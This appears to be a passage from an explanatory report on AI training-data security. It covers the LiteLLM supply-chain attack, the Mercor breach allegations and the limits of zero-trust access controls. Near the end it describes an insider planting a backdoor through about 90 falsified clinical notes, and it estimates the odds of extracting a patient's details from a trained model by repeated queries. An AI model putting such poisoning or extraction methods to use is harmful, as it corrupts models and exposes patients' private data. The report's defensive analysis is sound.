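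On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. They collected login credentials from any computer that installed them. According to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process.

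An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, but Nolan could not establish how the gang got it. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the attackers had also reached customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations (The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026)).

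Much of the data at risk concerned the people who produce training data. *Mercor Data Breach*, published by Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing Mercor, lists about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and other internal data. These are allegations based partly on the hackers' own claims. A labelling company that works for a hospital may similarly hold sensitive data about its workers as well as about patients.

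The best-documented protection against the malicious package was pinning, which means installing one exact version of each program. METU's notice reports that customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were unaffected because it pinned its components. Stricter pinning also records each file's hash and blocks any file that doesn't match. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) now lists hashes for the versions its developers have checked. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious, but waiting even a day before installing new releases would have avoided these two malicious ones.

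If the package did steal Mercor's credentials, credentials that expired quickly and gave limited access would have restricted what the thieves could do. One of the lawsuits alleges that Mercor did not require a second proof of identity at login or encrypt sensitive data (ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*). According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the same suit alleges that Mercor failed to limit which employees and systems could reach personal information or to watch for suspicious activity.

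The last two allegations may matter most. A second proof of identity protects a person's login, but usually not a key a program has stored on the machine. Encryption doesn't help if the system decrypts the files for whoever holds the stolen credential. If the gang's figures are right, the intruders reached candidates' records, videos and source code in one attack. That suggests that either Mercor had not separated them well or the attackers had stolen several credentials.

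Mercor's claims before the breach are harder to establish. Its undated job advertisement, *Security GRC Lead*, describes a continuous SOC 2 programme and an ISO 27001 programme that the company was "standing up now". The new employee would also build a formal process for assessing suppliers' security. The advertisement doesn't show which of these Mercor had in March 2026. LiteLLM's position is clearer. Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* announced after the attack that LiteLLM was seeking recertification under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which implies that it had held both certificates.

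If the health service sent a copy of its notes to a labelling company, it could lose them this way even if it ran its own systems perfectly. The labellers could instead work through a web portal on the health service's systems, so that the contractor never holds the collection. Somebody could still photograph the screen, but a stolen password at the contractor would no longer expose 20,000 notes at once.

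### What approved users and sources can still do

Zero trust works only if someone approves the right people, software and data. LiteLLM's malicious versions came from its normal page on PyPI, so a rule that allowed only official packages would not have blocked them. A language community could also approve its national newspapers as a source, verify every article's origin and still train its model on state propaganda.

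Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider, or a thief with valid credentials, may still reach anything the account has permission to use. A policy engine that looks for unusual behaviour could catch a labeller who downloads notes at three in the morning. It would be unlikely to stop a clinician who writes nine false notes a day among the genuine ones. In ten working days the clinician would have written 90 false notes, which may be enough for a simple backdoor. The log would record who wrote each note, which might deter the clinician, but it would help an investigation only after somebody noticed that a note was false.

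Limits on access can make data poisoned by an insider harder to find. If each labeller sees only their own notes, none can notice when a colleague's summaries always leave out the same side effect. To catch this, the service would need to give a reviewer access to a sample of every labeller's work.

Leakage through the finished model is also hard to prevent with access rules. The service can limit how many questions a user asks, but this mostly delays a leak. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the model reveal a certain patient's details. A user limited to 100 attempts a day has about a 10% chance of succeeding on the first day and a 95% chance within 30 days. The delay is still useful if somebody reviews the log and notices 3,000 similar questions.

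The owner of a public service has even less control. Rose and colleagues write that zero trust principles don't directly apply to a public resource that requires no login, because the organisation can't control who uses it or from what device. A ministry can slow down suspicious visitors to its public chatbot, but it has no employee records or approved laptops to check them against. Once somebody has downloaded a published model, its owner can't count the questions they ask it.

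Permissions on individual records do not control access to what a model has learned from those records. A doctor in one town may have permission to open 300 patients' notes, and the record system can enforce that limit every time. The model was trained on all 20,000 notes and stores what it learned in a single set of weights. When the doctor asks for a summary, the service can check permission for the notes supplied to the model with that request, but it has no comparable way to check permission for information stored in the weights.
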